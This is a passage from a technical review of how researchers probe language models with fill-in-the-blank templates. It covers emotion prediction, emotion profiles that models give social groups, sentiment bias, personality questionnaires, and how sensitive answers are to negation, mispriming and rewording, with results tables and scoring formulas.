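| Longformer | 30.9 | 35.8 | 0.645 |
| Longformer with mental-health text | 27.7 | 33.0 | 0.633 |
| Largest Flan-T5 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 0.532 |
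| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26.4 | 33.8 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 31.3 | 38.8 | 0.711 |
| GPT-4o, four similar examples | 36.4 | 43.6 | 0.738 |

RoBERTa has only 125 million parameters, but it restored the exact word slightly more often than GPT-4o did without examples. GPT-4o did better than RoBERTa when its instructions included four similar posts with their answers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the chat models of late 2026.

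The most common hidden word was "happy", in 2,999 of 52,632 cases, so a model that always answered "happy" would score 5.7%. The masked models did far better, but the smallest Flan-T5 tested did slightly worse, at 5.1%.

Shu and colleagues suggest that the masked models did well because they were trained to fill in blanks and had no instructions to interpret. The posts also contain strong hints. In one that begins "Feeling [MASK] after getting a role in a movie", the hidden word was "afraid", and the writer later mentions being scared that the director will find out they lack experience. A model could get this right from the word "scared", without working out how an inexperienced actor would feel.

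#### Credit for near misses

Shu and colleagues scored near misses with a lexicon in which crowdworkers had marked about 14,000 English words for ten properties. Eight are basic emotions from the psychologist Robert Plutchik's theory (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust), and the other two are positive and negative sentiment. Each word becomes a ten-element vector of ones and zeros. "Selfish", for example, has ones for anger, disgust and negative sentiment, and zeros elsewhere.

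The stricter score requires all ten numbers to match. The other gives partial credit:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of categories marked for the guess that are also marked for the writer's word, and recall is the share of categories marked for the writer's word that are also marked for the guess. Suppose the writer's word is marked for fear and negative sentiment, while the guess is marked for fear, sadness and negative sentiment. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, but the strict score is zero.

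All the models in the table beat the random vectors' average F1 of 0.322, so they had captured some information about the writers' emotions. RoBERTa was better at finding the word the writer used, but GPT-4o came closer to its meaning, beating RoBERTa on both vector scores even without examples.

Word choice may explain part of this difference. Shu and colleagues analysed the errors of the three best causal models, but not those of the masked models. People often wrote "happy", "scared", "sad", "tired" and "embarrassed", while the causal models overused "anxious", "grateful", "overwhelmed", "ashamed", "frustrated" and "relieved". The models also tended to choose milder words than people did, such as "afraid" for "terrified" and "angry" for "furious". Masked training rewards a model for matching the words people write, which may have helped RoBERTa keep up with the causal models on exact words.

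#### What emotion experts preferred

Many of the wrong answers were plausible. Shu and colleagues took 213 posts for which GPT-4o, even when given similar examples, had chosen a word whose vector differed from that of the writer's word. Three experts with doctorates in psychology compared the two words without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word in 97 cases, preferred the writer's in 89, and found both equally good in 5. In the remaining 22, all three experts gave different answers.

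The experts often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.21 out of a possible 1. When they preferred the writer's word, it was most often because it fitted other words in the post. They were more likely to choose GPT-4o's word for being suitably specific or for matching a published definition of the emotion.

These judgements suggest that the exact-word score is too harsh a measure of understanding emotions. But they only show which word an outsider found more plausible, and the writers took no part in the comparison.

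Grouping words into broad emotion categories can avoid some of the trouble with synonyms. *Contextual Information and Commonsense Based Prompt for Emotion Recognition in Conversation* (2022) used RoBERTa to fill a blank next to each utterance in a conversation, then used a thesaurus to assign the word to an emotion category, so "scared" and "afraid" can both count as fear.

Newer chat models have also had trouble with emotions that people don't show openly. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini and Claude on a different task from EXPRESS. In Chinese, GPT-5 scored 66.9 for apparent emotions and 57.6 for hidden ones. In English, no model scored above 38.3 for hidden emotions. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered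 "grievance", but the answer key listed "aversion/dissatisfaction". As with EXPRESS, such answers may not all be mistakes.

### Emotions linked to social groups

A model can also associate emotions with whole groups of people. Bao's attitude tests compared "like" with "dislike" for groups of names, while Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, let models describe the groups in their own words. They borrowed the wording from search engines, which complete "Why are Asian parents so" with suggestions such as "strict". For groups of people, the five templates were:

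- Why are [group] so [MASK]?
- What makes [group] so [MASK]?
- How come [group] are so [MASK]?
- Why are [group] always so [MASK]?
- Why are all [group] so [MASK]?

The study covered 382 groups, including professions, religions and nationalities. It tested BERT, RoBERTa, a multilingual version of each, and BART, the model that repairs damaged text.

For each group, Choenni and colleagues took a model's top 200 guesses from each template. Many of the 1,000 guesses were the same, which left about 300 to 350 different words. They looked these up in the same emotion lexicon that EXPRESS later used, and dropped the quarter or so that it didn't contain. The score for emotion e is the share of the remaining words that the lexicon links to it:

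score_e(group) = (1/n) Σ lexicon_e(w), where the sum runs over the n remaining words.

If 60 out of 240 words are marked for anger, the group's anger score is 0.25. The ten scores together form its emotion profile.

In the smaller RoBERTa's profiles, religious people and liberals scored highest on anger. The words for liberals included "phony", "mad" and "rabid". Gay people had a similar anger score but also scored high on disgust and fear, with words such as "dirty" and "filthy". Choenni and colleagues point out that studies of people have found the same link with disgust.

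These profiles mix emotions attributed to a group with emotions other people feel toward it. For example, "mad" describes what liberals supposedly feel, while "filthy" describes how someone else feels about gay people. A high fear score could likewise come from words for frightened people or for frightening ones, so the profiles don't show what a model predicts members of a group feel.

The method also gives the 200th guess the same weight as the first, even if its probability is tiny. Words that fit almost any group stay in the profile, and the prompt "Why are all [group] so" tends to draw complaints about any group. Differences between groups are therefore more informative than a single group's score.

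#### Differences between models

To compare two models, Choenni and colleagues calculated how similar each group's profile was to every other group's within each model. For each group, they then correlated the two models' rankings of these similarities, and they averaged the correlations over all groups.

The highest correlation was 0.44, between the smaller versions of RoBERTa and BART, which were trained on the same text. The small and large versions of the same model also shared their training text, but showed little or no correlation. This is evidence against the idea that a model's answers simply summarise its training text. Model size seems to matter too, although some of the disagreement could be noise from counting so many unlikely words.

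*Blacks is to Anger as Whites is to Joy?* (2023) compared the strength of predicted emotions across gender, race and religion. GPT-2, a causal model, mostly predicted more anger for Christians and more sadness for Jews than for the other religious groups. RoBERTa also linked religious people with anger, but the methods differ too much to treat this as a replication.

#### Changing the training text

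Choenni and colleagues then trained the smaller models further on news. They used 4,354 articles from each of five outlets (the *New Yorker*, the *Guardian*, Reuters, Fox News and Breitbart), and trained each model on one outlet's articles for a single pass, with the model filling in hidden words as in its original training.

Training on only about 1,000 articles changed the answers. RoBERTa described police with words such as "cold", "unreliable" and "deadly" after training on the *New Yorker*, but used words such as "polite", "loyal" and "exceptional" after training on Fox News. Reuters articles weakened the emotions in the profiles. *Guardian* articles produced stronger negative emotions towards conservatives and academics than Fox News articles did.

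These shifts support the view that the answers depend on the training text. However, training on fewer articles did not always change the profiles less, so some of the change may have come from the retraining itself rather than the articles' content. Choenni and colleagues also warn that they examined too few examples in detail to draw firm conclusions about the outlets.

### Words that lean positive or negative

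Researchers also use blanks to classify opinions. They add "It was [MASK]." to a review and compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". The result is misleading if the model gives one word a higher probability regardless of the review.

Suppose that after "It was" alone, a model gives "great" a probability of 0.06 and "terrible" 0.01. Adding a mildly negative review changes these to 0.03 and 0.02. "Great" is still more likely, so the researcher classifies the review as positive, even though it made "great" less likely and "terrible" more likely. Correcting for the prior would reveal this, because the ratio of "great" to "terrible" fell from 6 to 1.5. The same problem affects "I feel [MASK]." if a model gives "happy" a higher probability than "scared" before any context is added.

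Words in the review can also carry a positive or negative bias. Garg, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Measuring Token-Level Sentiment Bias in Pre-trained Language Models with Prompts*, tested this with 400 words labelled neutral in a reference collection. They used 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative reviews of films, restaurants and products, and worked mainly with RoBERTa models.

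One association test puts "It was [MASK]" after each review and records the probability of each neutral word in the blank. A word leans positive if its average probability is higher after positive reviews than after negative ones by a margin that depends on how much the probabilities vary from review to review.

The shift test adds a supposedly neutral word to the end of a review 5, 10 or 15 times, then checks whether the model's choice between "great" and "terrible" changes. The word leans negative if it makes the model misclassify positive reviews. The strength score divides each change in accuracy by the square of the number of repetitions, so the same change counts nine times as much after 5 repetitions as after 15.

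Garg and colleagues report that 157 of the 400 neutral words (39.25%) leaned positive or negative. In the association test, almost twice as many leaned negative as positive. Fine-tuning the models to classify reviews made this worse, and the number of words that leaned more than doubled in the smaller RoBERTa.

Some of these leanings may reflect real usage. A word like "refund" can be neutral in a dictionary but appear mostly in complaints, in which case the model has correctly learned how reviews use it. Repeating a word 15 times also produces text that nobody would write. But the two tests largely agreed, and their results are a good reason to try several pairs of label words before trusting an emotion score.

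### How Llama models organise emotion words

Besides checking single answers, researchers can use a model's probabilities to see which emotions it treats as related. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 models of three sizes in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*. These are causal language models, so the blank is the next word after the text.

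They had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions of emotional situations, and added "The emotion in this sentence is" to each one. They then recorded the probabilities that Llama gave to 135 emotion words as the next word. If Y_na is the probability of emotion a for situation n, the overlap between emotions a and b is:

C_ab = Σ_n Y_na × Y_nb

The overlap C_ab is large when the words for emotions a and b are both likely in the same situations. To build a tree from these overlaps, Okawa and colleagues divide C_ab by T_a, the total of a's overlaps with all emotions. Emotion a becomes a branch of emotion b if C_ab / T_a is above a chosen threshold and larger than C_ab / T_b.

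For example, suppose "optimism" and "joy" have an overlap of 4 and totals of 10 and 50, respectively. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.08, so with a threshold of 0.3, "optimism" becomes a branch of "joy". The idea is that "joy" usually fits when "optimism" does, but not the other way round.

The trees grew larger and deeper as the models grew from 8 billion to 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The much smaller GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree. The larger models grouped words much as people had in a 1987 study by the psychologist Phillip Shaver and others, in which the 135 words fell under love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear.

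The direction of the branches is less convincing than the grouping. Both ratios have the same numerator, so comparing them only shows which emotion has the larger total. "Joy" may end up above "optimism" because its meaning is broader or because it is a more common word. Word frequency alone would not explain why related emotions end up on the same branch.

Okawa and colleagues also tested whether the largest model could name a particular emotion. GPT-4o wrote 20 scenarios for each of the 135 words without using the word. Llama picked the exact word 15.2% of the time, but its answer was in the correct broad group, out of six, 87.1% of the time. This gap is much wider than the one between the exact-word and vector scores in EXPRESS, partly because matching one of six broad groups is far easier than matching all ten numbers in a vector.

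Adding a phrase such as "As a woman, I think" changed the answers. With a physically disabled speaker, Llama labelled 26.5% of all scenarios "frustration". With an Asian speaker, it often answered "shame" for scenarios about anger, fear or sadness.

For comparison, 60 people sorted one scenario per emotion into the six groups. Black participants and Llama's Black speakers tended to mistake fear for anger, while women and Llama's female speakers tended to mistake anger for fear. But only 16 of the participants were Black, and GPT-4o wrote all the scenarios, so these similarities need a larger test with scenarios written by people.

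### Questions about the model's own feelings

A first-person sentence doesn't necessarily test the model's own feelings. In EXPRESS, "I" refers to a Reddit user. In a short probe such as "I am afraid of [MASK].", the speaker is unspecified, as in the favourite-food probe. Chat models can make statements about themselves, but those statements are a different kind of evidence from a filled-in blank.

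Caron and Srivastava (2022) ran the closest test with an ordinary masked model in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*. They gave BERT a standard 50-item personality questionnaire with a blank in each statement, such as "I [MASK] worry about things." The options were "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always", scored from 1 to 5. The model's answer was the option with the highest probability.

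Ten items measure emotional stability, which is low in people who are often anxious or upset. BERT scored 22 out of 40, higher than about 60% of people in a large survey. Caron and Srivastava suggest that its near-average scores reflect the personalities of people in the training text.

A simpler explanation is that a model can get an average result by choosing the same word repeatedly. The scoring formula starts at 38, adds the answers to two items and subtracts the answers to the other eight. A model that answered "sometimes" to everything would score 38 + 6 − 24 = 20, while the median person scores 19. Some of the altered items are also hard to understand, such as "I [MASK] seldom feel blue."

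BERT's answers also depended heavily on the text before the question. Adding "I never get stressed out easily" raised its emotional stability score more than any other statement from the questionnaire. Across all the texts tested, the score ranged from nearly the lowest to nearly the highest found in people, so it doesn't seem to reflect a stable temperament.

These results fit better with the idea that BERT predicts what a particular writer would say. Caron and Srivastava collected personality descriptions from 404 people who had also taken the questionnaire. When BERT was given a person's description first, its scores correlated at about 0.4 with that person's own scores. The description gave BERT some information about the writer, but not enough to replace the questionnaire.

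Extra training can have a similar effect. *Chinese MentalBERT* (2024) hid keywords in a checklist of psychiatric symptoms. A general Chinese BERT tended to guess neutral words such as "tell", while a version trained on social media text about mental health guessed words such as "sadness" and "grief" for an item about death. But more emotional guesses aren't necessarily more accurate. In EXPRESS, extra training on mental-health text slightly lowered the scores of both RoBERTa and Longformer.

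Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment and manipulation of latent constructs in pre-trained language models*, tested 88 models, mostly of the BERT type, with questionnaires on anxiety and depression. They trained most of the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Then, instead of using blanks, they paired sentences such as "People whom I counted on disappointed me" and "It often happened to me". They reasoned that a pessimistic model would be more likely to infer that a single disappointment is part of a pattern.

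Models that scored high on anxiety also tended to score high on depression (a correlation of 0.77), as people do. The researchers then trained seven of the models on 200 gloomy sentences, and both scores rose. Training on hate speech had no significant effect on either score, so negative text alone does not explain the rise. Since so little training changed the scores, they may reflect a model's recent training text more than any lasting state.

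## What happens when the probe is reworded

If a probe measures what a model has learned, the model's answer should stay the same when the probe is reworded without changing its meaning, and should change when the meaning does. BERT-type models often fail both tests. Most of the evidence comes from factual probes, because researchers can use an answer key to tell which answers should change, but probes about preferences and feelings use the same kinds of sentence.

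### Adding "not"

In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) added "not" or a similar word to the probes in LAMA, so "Birds can [MASK]." became "Birds cannot [MASK]." The larger BERT ranked "fly" first both times. The log-probability of "fly" was −0.5 after "can" and −0.3 after "cannot", so the negation made it slightly more likely.

The table compares the larger BERT's guesses for the original and negated probes:

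| Part of LAMA | Pairs of probes | Same top guess (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptNet | 2,996 | 31.3 | 0.89 |
| SQuAD | 305 | 41.9 | 0.87 |
| T-REx, one-to-one relations | 937 | 22.7 | 0.47 |
| T-REx, many-to-one relations | 20,006 | 45.0 | 0.85 |
| T-REx, many-to-many relations | 13,096 | 54.2 | 0.89 |

The rank correlation compares how the model orders the words with and without "not" in the sentence, and it could be high simply because both sentences call for the same type of word. To check this, Kassner and Schütze changed the subject instead of adding "not", for example replacing Einstein with Newton in a probe about a birthplace. Except for one-to-one relations and birth dates, changing the subject altered the ranking more than adding "not" did.

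An unchanged guess isn't always a mistake, though. People usually deny things that somebody might believe, so "She was not born in Moscow" is more likely to be written about a woman with a Russian name than "She was not born in Lima". A model that predicts text well could reasonably put "Moscow" first with or without the "not".

*What BERT is not* (Ettinger, 2019) provides some evidence for this explanation. Ettinger took sentences from experiments on how people's brains respond to expected and unexpected words. For "A robin is a [MASK]." and "A robin is not a [MASK].", the options were "bird" and "tree". Both sizes of BERT gave the true completion the higher probability in all the affirmative sentences of this kind and in none of the negated ones, though hardly anyone would write that a robin is not a tree.

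Results were very different for sentences that people would naturally say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very [MASK].", with "easy" and "difficult" as options. The larger BERT favoured the true word in all eight comparisons with negated sentences of this kind, and the smaller one did in seven. In eight comparisons with less natural negated sentences, such as one saying that vitamins aren't very "good" or "bad", both models again never favoured the true word. The samples are small, but the pattern fits a model that has learned how people use "not" without learning how it changes whether a sentence is true.

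Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences were too rare in the training text. They trained a new BERT model on an artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences about 200 subjects. The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it was trained on but only 20% of new ones, even though these could be inferred from the training text ("not bad" from "good", for example). Rarity therefore doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When they fine-tuned BERT to label such sentences true or false, it labeled all the new ones correctly.

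"My favourite food is not [MASK]." would be a poor check on a food probe, because someone who writes that sentence probably names a popular food that readers would have expected to be the favourite. If "pizza" came first both with and without "not", the researcher would learn little about whether the model links pizza with liking.

### A stray word before the probe

Kassner and Schütze also put a misleading word in front of the probe. When "Talk?" came before "Birds can [MASK].", the larger BERT's top guess changed from "fly" to "talk". They call this mispriming, after psychology's priming experiments, in which one word influences a person's response to the next.

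They used only probes that the larger BERT had answered correctly, and tried four kinds of misprime. The first kind put a random word before the probe, such as "Dinosaurs?" before "Munich is located in [MASK]." The second used a correct answer to another probe of the same relation, such as "Somalia?". The third used a wrong answer that BERT had ranked high, such as "Prussia?". The fourth also used a wrong answer of this kind, but put 20 short neutral sentences, such as "Good to know.", between it and the probe.

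The table shows the percentage of correct answers that BERT lost:

| Part of LAMA | Probes | Random word | Answer to another probe | BERT's own wrong guess | Same guess, 20 sentences earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, one-to-one | 661 | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 7,034 | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| SQuAD | 51 | 33.3 | – | 68.6 | 60.8 |
| ConceptNet | 146 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 82.9 | 70.6 |
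| Google-RE birthplaces | 386 | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |

The one-to-one facts, all about capitals, held up best, and BERT had also scored highest on them originally. BERT lost nearly all the birthplaces, which fits the suspicion that it had been guessing them from people's names.

"Talk? Birds can talk." also reads like a question followed by its answer, so repeating the word may be a sensible prediction. That explanation is weaker when 20 sentences separate the question from the answer. In a more natural example from Kassner and Schütze, BERT completed "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of [MASK]" with "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem".

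A food probe has the same weakness if the text before it mentions a food. If that text says the speaker has just cooked soup, the model may fill in "soup" as the speaker's favourite food, whatever it has learned about that sort of person.

### When the context should change the answer

Sometimes the earlier text should affect the answer. In another of Ettinger's tests, a man complains about the red marks a woman's kiss has left on his face, then asks her to stop wearing something. People nearly always write "lipstick". Across the 34 items of this kind, an average of 74% of people gave the expected word, and the larger BERT's top prediction was right 35% of the time.

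When Ettinger shuffled the words of the first sentence, that score fell to about 17%, so BERT was using more than the individual words. But it often failed to infer what the story implied. When a man who wanted to cut lumber asked to borrow something from his neighbour, its top guesses were "car", "house" and "room".

Ettinger also swapped the people in a sentence. "Served" fits "which customer the waitress had [MASK]" better than "which waitress the customer had [MASK]". The larger BERT gave the expected word a higher probability in the right order in 86% of such items, but by more than 0.01 in only 43%. When people filled in the blank, the share who gave that word differed by an average of 23 percentage points between the two orders.

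#### Rotten apples

Do and Pavlick (2021), in *Are Rotten Apples Edible?*, tested whether context could override a default assumption. Their dataset, WINOVENTI, has 2,176 pairs of probes like this one:

- Zeke says that the apple is delicious. The apple is [MASK].
- Zeke says that the apple is rotten. The apple is [MASK].

The model should give "edible" a higher probability than "inedible" in the first probe and a lower one in the second.

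To find the defaults, Do and Pavlick used the larger BERT's trouble with negation, looking for words that it ranked high in both "The apple is [MASK]" and "The apple is not [MASK]". Crowdworkers supplied a contrasting word for each default. Do and Pavlick kept the pair only if BERT gave the default a higher probability than the contrasting word without any context. Other workers then wrote first sentences that differed in one word, and a final group removed ambiguous or trivial pairs.

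The percentages of correct choices were:

| | Default fits | Exception fits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT | 89.8 | 18.4 | 54.1 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 81.3 | 29.2 | 55.3 |
| Largest ALBERT, a related model | 77.7 | 32.4 | 55.1 |
| People | 91.1 | 90.2 | 90.7 |

A model that ignored the first sentence would choose the same word both times and get exactly half the answers right. All three models did only slightly better than that. The selection of defaults explains why BERT did especially badly on the exceptions, but it doesn't explain the low averages.

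Fine-tuning the smaller BERT only on exceptions improved its score on new exceptions but lowered its score on defaults. The model seems to have learned to choose the less usual word without learning when to do so.

These scores count only complete reversals. If "rotten" raised the probability of "inedible" from 0.01 to 0.03 while "edible" stayed at 0.05, the model would still fail the item. A contrast score would detect the change, so BERT may be more sensitive to context than 18.4% implies.

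### The same fact in other words

Paraphrases test the opposite requirement, that an answer should stay the same. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tests this with ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 LAMA relations. For example, "Seinfeld originally aired on [MASK]" and "Seinfeld premiered on [MASK]" should both give "NBC". In 95.5% of cases, graduate students agreed that sampled templates were paraphrases.

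For each subject, Elazar and colleagues compared the model's top answers for every pair of templates. n templates give n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so eight templates give 28. They measured consistency on the 31 relations that have one right object per subject, and limited the model's answers to each relation's possible objects.

| Model | Correct with LAMA's template (%) | Pairs that agree (%) | Correct with every template (%) |
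|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller BERT | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| Larger BERT | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| Smaller RoBERTa | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 |
| Larger RoBERTa | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| Always the commonest answer | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |

The larger BERT answered 48% of the facts correctly with LAMA's template, but only 29.5% correctly with every template. Agreement between its answers to different templates ranged from 92% for capitals to 44% for who owns a company or product. It named Nissan as the producer of a Nissan car, but Renault when the template used "created by".

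High agreement doesn't show that a model's answers are correct, because a model that always gives the same answer will agree with itself perfectly, as in the last row. Elazar and colleagues found the same problem when they trained the smaller BERT to give similar probabilities for paraphrases. On relations it hadn't trained on, agreement rose from 58% to 64% and accuracy from 46% to 47%. When they left the usual blank-filling task out of this training, agreement reached 81% but accuracy fell to 17%.

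The vectors at the blank mostly clustered by template, so the vector for "The capital of France is [MASK]." was closer to the one for the same sentence about another country than to the one for a paraphrase about France. The model can still give the right answer, since the prediction may depend on only part of the vector, but the wording strongly affects the rest.

### Searching for a better template

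If wording matters so much, a low score may be due to the template. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) searched for better templates automatically. They extracted phrases from Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of a known fact. They also translated existing templates into German and back to get paraphrases. Then they chose the templates that worked best on a separate set of facts.

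With one template per relation, the best method raised the smaller BERT's P@1 on T-REx from 31.1% to 34.1% and the larger one's from 32.3% to 39.4%. A weighted combination of many templates raised these scores to 39.6% and 43.9%. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in a template about sports positions improved accuracy on that relation by 23 percentage points.

Some of these gains came from repairing bad templates. The biggest gain, 60 points, came from replacing LAMA's religion template with "[s] who converted to [o]", which, unlike the original, fits the nouns in the answer key.

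#### How a template can supply the answer

Other gains are harder to credit to the model. A researcher needs known facts about the same relation to choose a template, and these facts show which answers are common even if none of them appear in the test. Antarctica is the correct answer for 72% of the examples about continents, so a template that makes "Antarctica" likely for any subject will score well whether or not the model has learned anything about the subject.

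Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, introduced OptiPrompt, which replaces the words of a template with vectors and adjusts them to give the right answers on 800 training facts per relation, leaving the model itself unchanged. They applied it to a copy of BERT with random parameters, which had learned nothing, and it still got some facts right, mainly by giving the most common answer.

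An earlier method, AutoPrompt, searches for strings of ordinary tokens. For predicting the positions that people had held, it found a template containing the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated". With this template, the model predicted "bishop" for every person.

Zhong and colleagues then divided the T-REx facts into two groups. The easy group contained those that a simple word-counting classifier or a randomised and retrained BERT could predict from the training facts. The smaller BERT's scores, in per cent, were:

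| Template | Easy facts (10,546) | Other facts (23,493) | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 41.5 | 24.3 | 31.1 |
| Best single template from Jiang's search | 47.0 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 | 48.6 |

Nearly all of AutoPrompt's improvement is on the easy facts. OptiPrompt also gained almost nine points on the harder ones, so it probably recovers some facts that the handwritten templates miss. But Zhong and colleagues warn that some of the harder facts may also be predictable from the training facts. Both methods also wrongly predict that Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, is in Antarctica.

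These results undermine the idea that a fill-in-the-blank score is a lower bound on a model's knowledge, at least for tuned templates. Preference probes have the same problem. If a researcher tries 50 wordings and keeps the one that best matches a survey of favourite foods, the match is no longer evidence that the model learned those preferences. To provide that evidence, the chosen wording would also have to match a different survey, or a group of people whose answers weren't used to choose it.

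### Hiding the subject

Researchers can test how much the template contributes by removing the subject. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021), Cao, Lin and colleagues changed "Steve Jobs was born in [MASK]." to "[MASK] was born in [MASK]." and recorded the larger BERT's probabilities for the second blank. They compared these with how often BERT gave each answer when the subjects were visible. The correlation was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations, both for templates written by people and for those found by a search.

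This comparison shows that the template largely determined which answers came up. But it combines all the subjects of a relation, so BERT could have given different people different birthplaces and still produced the same cities about equally often overall.

Cao and colleagues confirmed this with a new dataset, WIKI-UNI, which uses LAMA's relations but gives every answer to a relation equally often. The five most common answers cover only 8% of its probes on average, but BERT's five most common guesses covered 52%, close to the 58% on LAMA. BERT's P@1 fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI. Part of the drop may instead be because an even spread of answers includes more obscure places, which BERT had less text to learn about.

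They also found that the best templates were often those for which the model's guesses, made without a subject, resembled LAMA's answers. For the city where someone worked, "used to work in" scored 11.0%, while "was born in" scored 40.3%. Since "was born in" doesn't ask about work, its advantage must come from the cities the model tends to predict with it.

#### Do examples help?

Adolphs and colleagues put ten completed examples with similar subjects before the query, which raised the larger BERT's P@1 on T-REx from 32.5% to 44.8%. The largest gains were mainly on ambiguous relations, such as "is a". On Google-RE, which tests birth and death details, the score fell from 10.5% to 7.0%.

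Cao and colleagues tried ten random examples and saw a smaller gain, from 30.4% to 36.2%. They then looked at where the correct answer ranked among candidates of the same type, such as cities. Its position improved in 33% of cases, got worse in 31% and stayed the same in the rest. The examples seem to have helped BERT identify the type of answer needed, but not choose the correct answer within that type.

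Adding an example such as "Tom's favourite food is soup." to a food probe could likewise prevent answers like "the" and "here". It wouldn't necessarily improve the choice between foods, and it might make the model more likely to answer "soup".

#### The test applied to a favourite food

Cao and colleagues tested only facts, but the same check works for preferences. A researcher can compare BERT's ranking of foods for the second blank in "[MASK]'s favourite food is [MASK]." with its rankings for "Maria's favourite food is [MASK]." and the same sentence with other names. If the rankings are the same, they reflect the template and show only which foods BERT predicts after "favourite food is", whoever the sentence is about.

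For an ordinary first name, that may be the right result, since knowing that someone is called Maria tells you little about what she eats. A stronger test uses subjects whose tastes should differ, such as "The vegetarian's favourite food is [MASK]." If "steak" is just as likely when the subject is hidden, the model's prediction does not take account of the word "vegetarian", which should have ruled out steak.

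"My favourite food is [MASK]." has almost no subject to begin with, so most of the information in this probe comes from the template.

### Wording still matters in newer models

Newer chat models answer far more questions correctly than BERT and RoBERTa. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 causal models trained to follow instructions, including GPT-4.1 and six sizes of Qwen 3. The models wrote out their answers instead of filling a blank. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the questions, and two automatic checks removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the wordings asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

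For GPT-4.1, the results in per cent were:

| Test | Correct, original wording | Correct, average over wordings | Questions with conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3 | 37.4 | 30 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3 | 73.7 | 21 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0 | 89.7 | 15 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4 | 90.5 | 8 |

Rewording changed the verdicts on nearly a third of SimpleQA questions, but average accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out. Across all the models, up to 47% of questions had conflicting verdicts.

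Answers on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA were graded correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some conflicts are between a wrong answer and a refusal to guess. A change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count as a conflict, because both are graded incorrect. Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and longer written reasoning also improved consistency. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 date from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well be more consistent still.

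Rewording also changes the results of tests that, like fill-in-the-blank probes, compare probabilities. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded only the wrong options in a set of easy science questions, and accuracy fell by 12% to 13% in causal models with one to eight billion parameters. It reports that frontier models are also sensitive to phrasing. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) compared the probabilities that models gave to the same options when a sentence was paraphrased. The average correlation was below 0.2 for every model except a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen, where it was above 0.7.

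Rewording may have less effect on choices between two courses of action. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 decision prompts, including one in which rain falls on both an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. In four models, rewording caused no statistically reliable change in how often the model put the subject (here, the dog) first. However, these are overall rates, and Faghih's results show that such rates can stay the same while many individual answers change.

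### Reducing the effect of wording

The simplest remedy is to average over several templates. Jiang and colleagues average the log-probabilities:

score(w) = (1/K) Σ log p(w | template i), where the sum runs over the K templates.

Applying the softmax to these scores turns them back into probabilities. Averaging logarithms penalises a word that any one template makes very unlikely. Suppose that "pizza" has probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04 with two templates, while "chicken" has 0.12 and 0.001. The plain averages are 0.05 for pizza and about 0.06 for chicken, so chicken ranks higher. Averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.049 for pizza and 0.011 for chicken, so pizza ranks higher. Jiang and colleagues found that averaging logarithms worked better on facts than plain averaging.

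Averaging the three best templates for each relation, instead of using only the best, raised the smaller BERT's accuracy from 31.6% to 35.9%. Averaging the best five gave 35.1%, so adding weaker templates doesn't always help. Averaging also can't remove the effect of a phrase that every template contains, such as "favourite food is".

An average also doesn't show how much the answers vary. Faghih and colleagues recommend reporting a model's average accuracy across wordings, along with the share of questions it gets right with every wording and the share it gets right with at least one. The last measure is lenient, because each extra wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly. For a question with no right answer, such as a favourite food, a researcher could report how many templates lead the model to rank pizza first and the range of probabilities it gives pizza.

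Contrast scores correct for shared wording more directly, because any effect that is the same in both sentences cancels out. Researchers still need several templates, since the same phrase may affect the two sentences differently.

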